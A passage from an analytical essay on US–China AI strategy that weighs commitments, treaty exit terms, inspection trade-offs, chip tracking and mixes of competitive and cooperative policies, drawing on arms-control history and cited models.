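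A government's promise is more convincing if it puts down a deposit that it loses only by breaking its word. If the deposit is 60, an aggressive government would no longer gain by attacking. A public promise works a bit like this, with the country's reputation as the deposit, but that reputation may be worth much less than 50 to a government that no longer needs allies. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival.

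Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Plan A's proposal to put American data centres in Mongolia would provide similar collateral. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival government at the same time. The collateral would also have to grow in value, because an amount that seems enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

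Other measures would need no new technology. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes. It could also tighten the rules on the use of force. Presidents have sometimes ordered limited attacks without asking Congress first. They then reported the attacks within 48 hours and had 60 days to end the fighting. A surprise attack with AI-designed weapons might be over before either deadline, so a requirement to consult Congress beforehand would be a stronger safeguard.

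Developers could also include respect for sovereignty in the rules they train their models to follow. This would be a useful signal but a weak guarantee, because the government could easily remove the rule. China would also have to believe that there was no second model without the rule.

The most ambitious ideas would make an attack physically difficult. One is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. It would have to determine who started the war, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false evidence. A weapon that stops working over another country's territory is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. But an enemy that could fake evidence of an American attack could use this mechanism to switch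 off American defences. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar automatic penalty, since United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

These measures work better while rivals are still uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If China would attack only above 7 per cent, halving the 40 per cent figure lowers the risk to 5 per cent and prevents a war. But if the first two probabilities rise to 100 per cent, the risk is 40 per cent, and the same measures reduce it only to 20. The United States should therefore start well before it is close to superintelligence. It also helps that the promise may only need to hold until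 China catches up.

However, introducing rules on AI weapons early could make rivals think that such weapons are nearly ready and lead them to speed up their own work.

### How an agreement should end

A government that doesn't know how an agreement will end may hesitate to sign it, and one that expects it to collapse may start preparing to race. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement limiting the computing power developers may use for training, and considers when to loosen that limit. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed lists conditions for ending it once its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a member can leave.

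| The limits loosen when | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Nobody can dispute the date | AI may be no safer, and companies can prepare to race |
| Harmful AI incidents become rare | Courts and insurers already measure some of the damage | Someone could stage an incident, and stronger AI may behave differently |
| Protection against the main risks is good enough | It comes closest to measuring safety | Governments and experts may disagree about what is enough |
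| The members have set up a joint AI project | It reduces the competition that makes AI dangerous | A state whose membership is essential could block it |

Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions, with the limit already in force. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave at four months' notice in response to extraordinary events. This exit is mainly meant for a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete.

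This allows any member that wants to race to let the agreement lapse by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing the extension. Automatic renewal would prevent that, but fewer governments would sign. Finke gives considerable weight to national sovereignty because a government with no legal way out may decide to cheat.

Withdrawing from the agreement openly is less dangerous than breaking it in secret, because a country that keeps to the notice period gives its rivals four months to prepare before it starts the prohibited work. But a country might start in secret and give notice only when it had nearly finished, so inspections would have to continue until the notice period ended. Withdrawal clauses have also caused disputes. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still don't accept that North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation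 Treaty in 2003.

Five years looks long beside Gan's dates, but the two aren't directly comparable because AI could still improve under Finke's limit through better data and methods. Shorter terms would let governments adjust inspections as cheating became faster, but would also give companies more deadlines to prepare for. The two sides might do best to keep the five-year term and review the speed and cost of detection every few months.

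### More than two parties

Gan cites earlier work on international cooperation which found that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them. Each additional country also lowers the chance that all of them comply. If Washington needs five other countries to comply and is 80 per cent confident in each, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5 ≈ 33 per cent, assuming that they decide independently. For even odds, it would need to be about 87 per cent confident in each.

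However, a country with few chips could break the agreement without threatening anyone's security. The United States and China could accept strict inspections of each other and ask most other countries only to report their chips and refuse to host secret data centres. They would also have strong reasons to press any country that stayed outside to join. The agreement would then need high trust between two or three governments and much less among the rest.

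Other countries might help the United States and China trust each other. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" because they have technical skills and ties to both sides. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so governments rely increasingly on audits and certificates. Tran argues that this gives influence to whoever runs the audits. When Washington and Beijing can't verify each other's claims, a swing state could certify those claims or translate between the two countries' rules.

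A certificate from an outside auditor builds less trust when the auditor's independence is in doubt. In the earlier example, the United States had 30 per cent trust in China. If a Singaporean auditor would report cheating 60 per cent of the time, a clean report raises American trust to 52 per cent, as an American inspection would. If American officials suspect that pressure from Beijing would keep the auditor quiet, and put the chance of a report at 20 per cent, trust rises to only 35 per cent.

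Tran's swing states also gain from avoiding firm commitments, since this keeps both great powers interested in them. That incentive could make them good hosts for negotiations but rather timid inspectors. An inspection team from several countries would be harder to intimidate, especially if any member could publish a dissenting report.

Middle powers could also build advanced AI themselves. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They want what they call bridge powers to act before they become more dependent on the United States and China. If the partnership succeeded, its members would keep more of their sovereignty and have more say over how the world governs AI. It would also create another centre of power that Washington and Beijing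 would have to trust.

### Joint projects and unipolarity by consent

A joint project that included the leader could have the opposite effect. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends a project that has a monopoly on AGI, by law or in practice, and limits the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Such a project would produce a unipolar outcome that its members had agreed to. Bostrom's peaceful singleton could arise in much the same way.

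Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It prefers Intelsat to the more familiar models of the Manhattan Project and CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, not for war or science. A group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of frontier models outside it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and run the project from day to day, while other members would have real influence over a fairly small number of decisions.

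This requires much less of Washington than an equal partnership would. The other members would get a share in a project that might otherwise go ahead without them. But they could not outvote the United States where a simple majority was enough, so they would be protected only on the few decisions that needed wider support. They would also have to trust the United States not to take over the project once it had succeeded. Dividing control of the chips and weights among several countries would make a takeover harder, though a host with most of the researchers could probably train a new model before long.

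China is the biggest difficulty. A project of democracies relies on countries that already trust each other fairly well, and its monopoly would last only while China was behind or willing to accept the ban. The Chinese government might see the project as an American bid for dominance, backed by its allies. Intelsat had a similar limit, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two AGI projects might not coexist as peacefully as two satellite networks could if each side expected the winner to dominate.

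If China joined, the monopoly would have much broader consent, but both great powers would have to give up the chance of winning alone and help create something that might become more powerful than either of them. Finke doubts that states would often want this, and so worries about making a global project a condition for ending an agreement. A global project seems more realistic as a later step, after several years of inspections have raised trust well above the level a simple pause requires.

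Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a looser arrangement, an international forum led by the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Members would get access to the technology without necessarily gaining any control over it. A country that depended on that access would have to trust the United States not to cut it off, so the offer would probably appeal more to American allies than to China.

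## Where the two packages conflict and where they overlap

Inspections thorough enough to prove a rival's compliance can build trust, but they may also reveal where the rival is vulnerable to attack. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is doing no banned training, for example, may also learn which military systems depend on the building. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Most of the conflicts between the competitive and cooperative packages stem from this trade-off.

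### The transparency–security trade-off

States rarely limit weapons, though they often have good reason to, since an arms race is expensive and may leave neither side any stronger. Coe and Vaynman argue that the fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this. A state that meant to comply could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so they looked for a reason an honest state would refuse.

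In the model, state B could arm in secret, and state A could respond by arming too or by attacking. B can admit inspectors or stay closed, in which case A has to rely on spies and satellites to monitor it. Any deal has to meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that B must expect to lose by cheating. If one ignores the discount on future payoffs, B complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

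Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides in total, and A could offer B all of it as a reward for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than without a deal, and k is what the effort costs. If λ is 10 per cent, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.2, A has to detect at least 11 per cent of efforts that haven't yet succeeded. If G is 20 instead, A has to detect at least 89 per cent.

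The security requirement is that A must not learn so much from its inspections that it would rather attack or race than keep the deal. More intrusive inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict, and beyond some point B is safer without a deal. The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum level of inspection, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If A needs a 60 per cent chance of detection but B is safe only up to 45 per cent, they can't agree. If better equipment raises B's limit to 75 per cent, any level from 60 to 75 per cent satisfies both requirements.

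The model implies that if inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would respond to cheating as quickly as to open arming, so signing would not put A at a military disadvantage. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection to a safety treaty. But Coe and Vaynman assume that B can't arm very far before A reacts, which may be false for an AI system that improves itself within weeks.

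Iraq shows how a government can look guilty when it refuses inspection for reasons other than hiding weapons. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To verify the suspension, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it must be hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

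Engineers can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

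### Two tests for a dual-use technology

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies and proposes two tests. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

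| | Few uses | Used throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from the 1970s, satellites: almost no agreements |

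Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone", and the Space Shuttle shows why. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American negotiators insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that claim. By 1984 the Reagan administration was also warning that inspections of spacecraft would reveal too much.

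A technology can move from one cell to another. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because Soviet civilian and military rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military rockets stood in hardened silos, and American analysts could easily tell them from civilian ones.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fail both tests. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that governments limit what people do with AI instead of which systems they may have, since the effects of an action are easier to observe. This could work for a ban on AI-run attacks on hospitals. It would do little against a system that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because other governments would see the violation only when it was too late to respond.

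The study's historical record may be too pessimistic a guide to AI treaties, most of which would limit chips. The study left out components such as microprocessors, and inspectors can at least count chips, whereas they can't count copies of a program.

### Whether a superintelligence project would pass

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think an agreement on superintelligence alone could. They argue that a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres, and nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. A rival could watch its construction by satellite, much as spies could count the battleships limited by the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had no inspections.

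They made this argument in December 2024 and said in a footnote that it might fail if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms let them use much smaller training runs. Algorithms are improving fast enough that a project might need only a ninth as many chips after two years.

The chips' activity may not reveal the project either, because in 2026 a frontier developer can serve customers, armed forces and its own AI researchers from the same data centre. From outside the building, thousands of copies of a model designing their successor could look much like thousands of copies writing software for banks.

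Nothing else would depend on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors would have to examine the data centres and models that developers were using to build it, and hospitals and armies may already use those too.

Katzke and Futerman would deal with part of this problem by keeping superintelligence training away from the chips that run military AI, which they think would take relatively little effort. Separating research from all other work could be expensive, though. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its customers need 80,000 by day and 40,000 by night. If research can use whatever is free, it gets 40,000 chips on average. If customers and research have to be in separate buildings, the company must reserve 80,000 chips for customers, and research gets 20,000. The company would not welcome this, though a government that wanted to slow AI down might.

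So a superintelligence project probably wouldn't pass either test as the industry works now, but governments could change that by requiring separate research sites, just as missile silos made military rockets easier to recognise. Katzke and Futerman add that a race is so dangerous that states would accept losing some secrets to avoid one. That is plausible, but if superintelligence is decisive, the reward for cheating is also enormous, so a rival will demand more inspection. History isn't encouraging either. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

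### The instruments in pairs

Two policies conflict logically if no government could pursue both, however much money or technology it had. They conflict practically if a government could pursue both by spending more or using better tools. They conflict in signalling if pursuing one makes rivals less likely to believe that the government will pursue the other.

| Competitive policy | Cooperative policy | Kind of conflict | What would reduce it |
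|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Inspection | Logical for a hidden project, practical for weights and methods | Tools that reveal only compliance |
| Export controls | Joint chip accounting | Practical | An amnesty for smuggled chips and a fair share of new ones |
| Military use of frontier models | Access to their data centres | Practical, and severe | Separate military sites with few chips |
| One central project | Outside oversight | Practical | Civilian control and a legal right of access |
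| Public talk of winning | Promises of restraint | Signalling | Actions that would be costly to fake |

**Secrecy and inspection.** A government can't declare all its large data centres and also keep one of them secret, and no technology will remove that conflict. It could hide how capable its best model is under an agreement that limits the size of training runs, but not under one that caps capability, as Plan A would, because inspectors would need to know how capable the model is. Protecting weights and methods is a practical problem, because inspectors may need someone to rerun part of a training run. Hashes and a guarded facility could keep most of the details from them, as the factory sensor did for permitted missiles.

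A neutral inspector could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether each side had complied. But spy agencies can infiltrate neutral inspectorates, as the CIA did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. One side may also want inspections more than the other. During the Cold War the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it asked for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. China can learn a good deal about American data centres from newspapers and planning records, so the more closed side may again have less to gain from inspections.

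Export controls and chip accounting need many of the same records. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, and the three that include export controls on AI chips also track chip production. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, members would normally refuse to let chips go to countries outside the agreement. But current American controls treat China as an outsider, and an agreement without China would be of limited use.

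Suppose Chinese companies own 1.5 million chips that they made or bought legally and 300,000 that they smuggled. A company that declared its smuggled chips might expose itself and its suppliers to American prosecution. If no company declared its smuggled chips, a sixth of China's chips would be missing from its first declaration, and American inspectors might mistake the missing chips for a secret government project. An amnesty would solve most of the problem.

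Fairness may be harder to settle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to an agreement that, after years of export controls, froze each country's share of chips. If the United States insisted on a permanent lead while promising equal access, the two packages would logically contradict each other.

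**Military use and access to data centres.** The trade-off is probably worst here. An army that plans its operations with frontier models won't want foreign inspectors near the chips that run them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided a similar problem by monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants closely while leaving out military bases. Coe and Vaynman think a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

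An AI agreement could likewise exempt small military sites. At realistic speeds, a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to match the computing power used to train Grok 4, so the exemption would do little harm under a loose limit. But the same site could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in six days. Armed forces may also want far more than 5,000 chips, and several exempt sites could combine their computing power.

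Cyber weapons make inspections harder still. Bombs are just as useful after inspectors count them, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, so listing them would compromise them. Inspectors would have to confirm that a military site was not training a banned model, but without seeing what software the site ran. The traffic gateways might eventually allow this.

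Merging AI companies into one project would make AI development easier to inspect in some respects, because there would be fewer sites and nobody could mistake the project for an ordinary business. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect an international monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than an agreement that leaves many developers in place. But a national project run by the defence ministry would put AI research next to military secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are less risky where civilian firms own the sites and play no part in security. Centralisation could therefore make military use easier to recognise but make it harder to allow inspections without exposing military secrets.

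Who runs the project may matter more than how many projects there are. A civilian agency with its own buildings could admit foreign inspectors, and a law passed before the project began could give domestic auditors access. Adding these access rights later would be harder, when officials could call any new visitor a security risk.

**Talk of winning and promises of restraint.** A president can tell voters that the country will win the AI race and privately tell a rival that it will accept limits. The two statements contradict each other only if winning means lasting dominance. Otherwise, the slogan weakens the promise only to the extent that it makes the rival doubt it. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States would honour a limit. It expects to hear talk of winning 90 per cent of the time from a government that plans to race, and 70 per cent of the time from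 one that would honour a limit, because the slogan is popular. Hearing it lowers China's estimate only to 44 per cent (0.35/0.80). If China expected a government that would honour a limit to talk this way only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall to 18 per cent.

Public slogans are weak evidence when every politician uses them. A budget for a project to build superintelligence first would be much stronger evidence, and a speech about friendship would not outweigh it. Changes of leadership might help, since Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may hedge by signing lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

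### Instruments that serve both packages

Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that various policies would be worth having whether governments ended up with a non-proliferation regime, verified limits or an international monopoly. Five instruments look useful both to a government that is racing and to one that is negotiating:

- protecting weights from theft
- tracking chips
- gathering intelligence on rival projects
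- testing models
- safety research

Each of them can still fail in a hard case.

Both packages require protecting model weights from theft. A racing government wants to keep its lead, and a government that has signed a limit on training wants to stop thieves from obtaining a model that nobody may now train. But this security can conflict with inspection. If a company bars visitors from bringing electronics into its data centre, and Chinese inspectors ask to install a device that measures the chips' activity, the company has reason to object because the device could be a bug. The two governments could build the device together and agree that it never leaves the site. Good security also makes part of the inspectors' work easier, since a sealed building has fewer cables to watch.

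Using encryption and background checks to protect a data centre from theft is compatible with the mutual vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues want. Putting the data centre in a bunker is not, because that protects it from attack.

**Tracking chips.** The United States could require exported AI chips to report their location. One method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within a four-millisecond round trip must be within 600 kilometres of it. If a company in Kuala Lumpur bought the chip and someone smuggled it to China, the replies would take too long and the seller would know it had moved.

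Five years later, the United States and China sign a treaty and want to use the same chips to check each other's declarations. China objects that an American company holds the secret keys that identify the chips. The company might be able to fake the location of American chips or switch Chinese ones off. Precise locations could also help the United States choose targets. Older chips and most Chinese-made ones lack the location feature, and knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing.

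Chip tracking can serve both packages only if its designers plan for users who don't trust the United States. The governments could fix some of this problem by letting engineers from both countries examine the design, using servers in several countries, and reporting only whether each chip was at a declared site. Planning for this at the start would be much cheaper than replacing millions of chips later. Even then, Chinese buyers who had spent five years learning to defeat the tracker might be reluctant to trust it, and so might American officials who knew about their efforts.

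Good intelligence on rival projects helps a racing government judge its lead, and it can replace some inspections under a treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the superpowers' first missile limits possible in 1972, eight years after a proposed freeze failed.

Suppose an American agent inside a Chinese laboratory reports a secret data centre. If Washington shows other governments the evidence, Beijing may identify the agent, leaving the United States less able to detect the next violation. But without the evidence, other governments may not believe the accusation. Washington could ask to inspect ten sites, including the suspicious one, to reveal less about its source. This works only if the treaty allows such inspections at short notice. The United States could also use the same intelligence to aim an attack, so China might treat a request for ten inspections as a way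 of completing a target list.

A government needs skilled testers to find out whether its own companies' models are dangerous, and it would also need them to negotiate a limit on dangerous capabilities. The hard case is a test of whether a model can shut down a power grid. A realistic test requires detailed knowledge of how to attack a grid, so sharing the test with China could amount to sharing a weapon. If the government shared only the result, China would have to take the testers' word for it. And if the test shows that the model can shut down a grid, the armed forces will want to use the model.

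The two countries could instead begin with tests of whether a model disobeys its operators or hides its actions. Those tests also reveal information about the model, but it is less useful to an attacker. A law separating the testing body from offensive cyber units would help too, although a president who wanted the results could probably get them.

Safety research may be hard to share, even though every government's interest in keeping control of its AI makes it look like the easiest area for cooperation. Hatz describes work by Jeffrey Ding that points to this difficulty in American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. A general description of complex safety technology is not enough, so engineers have to work closely together. This requires a high degree of trust because each side may expose sensitive information.

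American researchers could publish the idea of an electronic lock, like those on nuclear weapons, that stops a military AI system from acting without a valid code. But helping China make its own lock reliable would require studying the system it controlled, which Chinese officers would be very unlikely to allow. A working lock could also make the system safe enough to deploy sooner. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger because it encourages developers to release less mature systems faster. Governments can still share general methods and findings about how AI systems fail, but they should not assume that all safety research reduces the risk of a race.

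## Whether one government can pursue both

A government that doesn't know whether a lead in AI will be decisive may want something from each package. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on American strategy, lays out eight possible worlds that such a government might have to prepare for. They combine the two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to build the best models.

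The competitive package suits a world where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. Washington might then need a secret national project and the tightest export controls it could enforce. Even then, the essay considers an agreement with China to limit development while safety work catches up, though it expects such a deal to be fragile. If copying were easy, a single national project would add little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. If copying were hard and China weren't racing, the United States could safely slow down by itself, but China would probably start racing as soon as the Americans succeeded.

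A government can combine the packages in at least four ways. It can build a lead first and negotiate later, compete in some areas while cooperating in others, offer to restrain itself if its rival does the same, or invest only in things that would help in most of these worlds.

### Lead first and negotiate later

A government with a long lead has time to stop for safety and more to offer in negotiations, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's plan. In Gan's model of a pause, measures that slow the follower also give the leader longer to respond if the follower cheats, so hawkish policies could support an agreement.

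Gan's follower needs twelve months to catch up with the leader. Chip restrictions would lengthen that time by slowing the follower's own research, and secrecy would lengthen it by slowing the spread of knowledge from the leader.

| Measure against the follower | Months it needs to catch up | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Halve the growth of its research capacity (chip restrictions) | 13.3 | 24% |
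| Cut the speed of its own research by a quarter (chip restrictions) | 13.5 | 24% |
| Halve the rate at which it learns from the leader (secrecy) | 14.9 | 18% |

In the last column, the leader pauses alone for as long as it can without losing its lead, and does safety research in the meantime. A full-speed race would have an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. But these figures apply only if the danger ends once one country has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's AI could still cause a catastrophe after that, a twelve-month pause would leave the chance at 94 per cent.

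Secrecy does best in the table partly because halving is a large cut. In a simpler version of the model, a 10 per cent cut in either the follower's own research or the spread of knowledge adds about 0.6 months.

Gan's follower keeps to a fixed programme whatever the leader does, but real restrictions might convince Beijing that Washington wants dominance. Beijing might then spend more on AI or hide more of its work. Another of Gan's calculations suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the follower does more research of its own, so that copying supplies 41 per cent of its initial progress instead of 81 per cent but its initial speed is unchanged. It then needs only 7.6 months to catch up, and the agreement can last until month 2.5 instead of month 18.9. The follower catches up sooner because copying slows down as the gap closes but its own research doesn't.

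A measure that adds a month or two if China accepts it could therefore take away more than four months if China fully makes up for it. China appears to be trying to make up for the restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they are building their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also thinks they are probably many years behind, in which case the restrictions would work for now.

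A bigger lead can also make the follower less interested in a deal. Gan's main example assumes that an open race would give each country half the control over what follows. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement could last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it could last only until month 2.9. The leader could try to offset this by promising the follower more than it would get in a race, but it would then give away part of what it had competed for.

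The main weakness of leading first is that the time to negotiate may never come. Officials will say the country can't risk stopping when its lead is short, and will ask why they need a deal when it is long. A follower that expects worse terms every year might sign early, as China does in Plan A. The leading government therefore has a good reason to open talks while its lead is still modest, before the follower has given up on a fair agreement or decided to use force.

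### Compete in some areas and cooperate in others

Rivals that distrust each other can still agree to avoid a practice that would benefit neither. For example, neither the United States nor China would benefit from an AI system that launched nuclear missiles by mistake, so each can believe the other doesn't want one. They have less reason to trust each other about an AI system that finds submarines, because either side would gain from having it.

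Perry World House (2026) is looking for agreements of the first sort in a new project on AI and nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and nuclear states are investing in deterrence instead of arms control. But Perry World House thinks the combination of AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other parts of either field.

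Perry World House argues that an AI agreement reached now could stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. This is its reply to the common objection that AI changes too fast for treaties. It also argues that the role of private companies can help, because much of their testing practice is already public and diplomats can refer to it without exposing a secret weapons programme.

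The areas are hard to keep apart, though. A model that plans supply convoys can also help choose targets. Disputes spread from one area to another, too. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend AI talks because of a dispute over chips.

Rivals will also find it easiest to agree on whatever matters least to the balance of power. A ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches would remove a real danger, but both countries could comply fully and still race to superintelligence. Cooperation by area is therefore a good policy if no lead will be decisive, since accidents and misunderstandings are then among the worst risks, but it does not limit the most dangerous competition if a lead will be decisive.

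### Offer restraint if the rival accepts it too

A government can announce that it will hold back if its rival does, and otherwise go ahead. This protects it from holding back alone, and it can learn something about the rival's intentions from the rival's answer.

Gan's results show why the condition might be worth insisting on. Suppose the leader adopts a domestic rule that slows its AI development whenever the monthly risk gets too high, while the follower keeps racing. Ignoring the follower, the rule cuts the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because most of the slowdown comes late, when AI is very dangerous and the follower can catch up.

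A limited pause at the start does much better. If the leader pauses alone for a year, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29 per cent, nearly as low as the 27 per cent if both countries pause. The follower's cooperation matters more after that, because a two-year pause by both would lower the chance to 7 per cent. So a leader could begin alone, with a deadline, and continue only if the follower joined. But this conclusion is fragile, because the figure for the two-year pause rises to 79 per cent if the follower's AI can still cause a catastrophe after the leader finishes.

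In December 1979, NATO made a conditional offer of this kind, known as the dual-track decision. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO said it would put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983. Meanwhile, the United States would offer talks on limiting such missiles on both sides, and NATO would reconsider the number if the talks made progress.

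For several years this seemed to have failed. The Soviet Union had reason to hope that huge protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without any concession from Moscow. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. That month NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some historians believe Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack.

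Talks resumed in 1985, and the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, including every SS-20. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

Supporters of the dual-track decision say the Soviet Union would never have given up its missiles if NATO hadn't deployed its own. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce military spending. Both explanations are plausible, and one case isn't enough to decide between them. The case does show that a government can carry out a threat and still reach an agreement on the same weapons, though the agreement took eight years, during which relations became much more dangerous.

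An AI version would have to work faster. The United States might announce that it will open an enormous training centre in January 2028 unless China accepts inspectors and a joint limit on training by then. Chinese officials could watch the building go up, as Soviet officials could watch the preparations for NATO's missiles. NATO could later remove its missiles, but closing the training centre would not erase what the United States had learned there. A better threat would therefore be both visible and easy to reverse, such as more data centres for serving customers or tighter export rules.

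A conditional offer fails if the rival doubts either the promise to hold back or the threat to race. If Beijing thinks Washington will race whatever happens, it has no reason to accept limits. If it thinks Americans will slow down anyway, it can wait, as Moscow did. Inspectors must also be able to check compliance before the honest side has lost much time, which isn't yet possible for most limits on AI.

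### Invest only in what helps either way

A government could also delay the choice and invest in measures useful in either future, such as protecting model weights and testing models. It would then not need to predict which future will arrive, rivals would have less reason for alarm, and it could negotiate more quickly later.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* has a broader list of priorities that hold across most of its worlds, including computing power, energy, manufacturing, research, talent, alliances, the spread of American systems abroad, and the management of AI risks. Most of these would strengthen the United States in any future, but to a Chinese observer, a programme to build more data centres and power stations than anyone else looks very much like racing. The list would therefore suit a government that wants to be strong in every future, but it would reassure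 China less than joint work on testing would.

The narrower list of shared instruments, by contrast, is fairly harmless, but a government that did nothing else for three years could end up with neither a lead nor a treaty. It might learn from good tests that its companies' models were dangerous, yet have no agreement that would let those companies stop safely. Shared instruments are probably best used in the first year or two, while the government looks for evidence about which world it is in.

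### When a mix is worth choosing

A made-up example shows when a government should prefer a mix of the two packages to either one alone. Each policy gets one score for a world where a lead in AI is decisive and another for a world where it isn't.

| Policy | A lead is decisive | No lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive package | 6 | 2 |
| Cooperative package | 2 | 8 |
| Good mix | 5 | 5 |
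| Poor mix | 3 | 3 |

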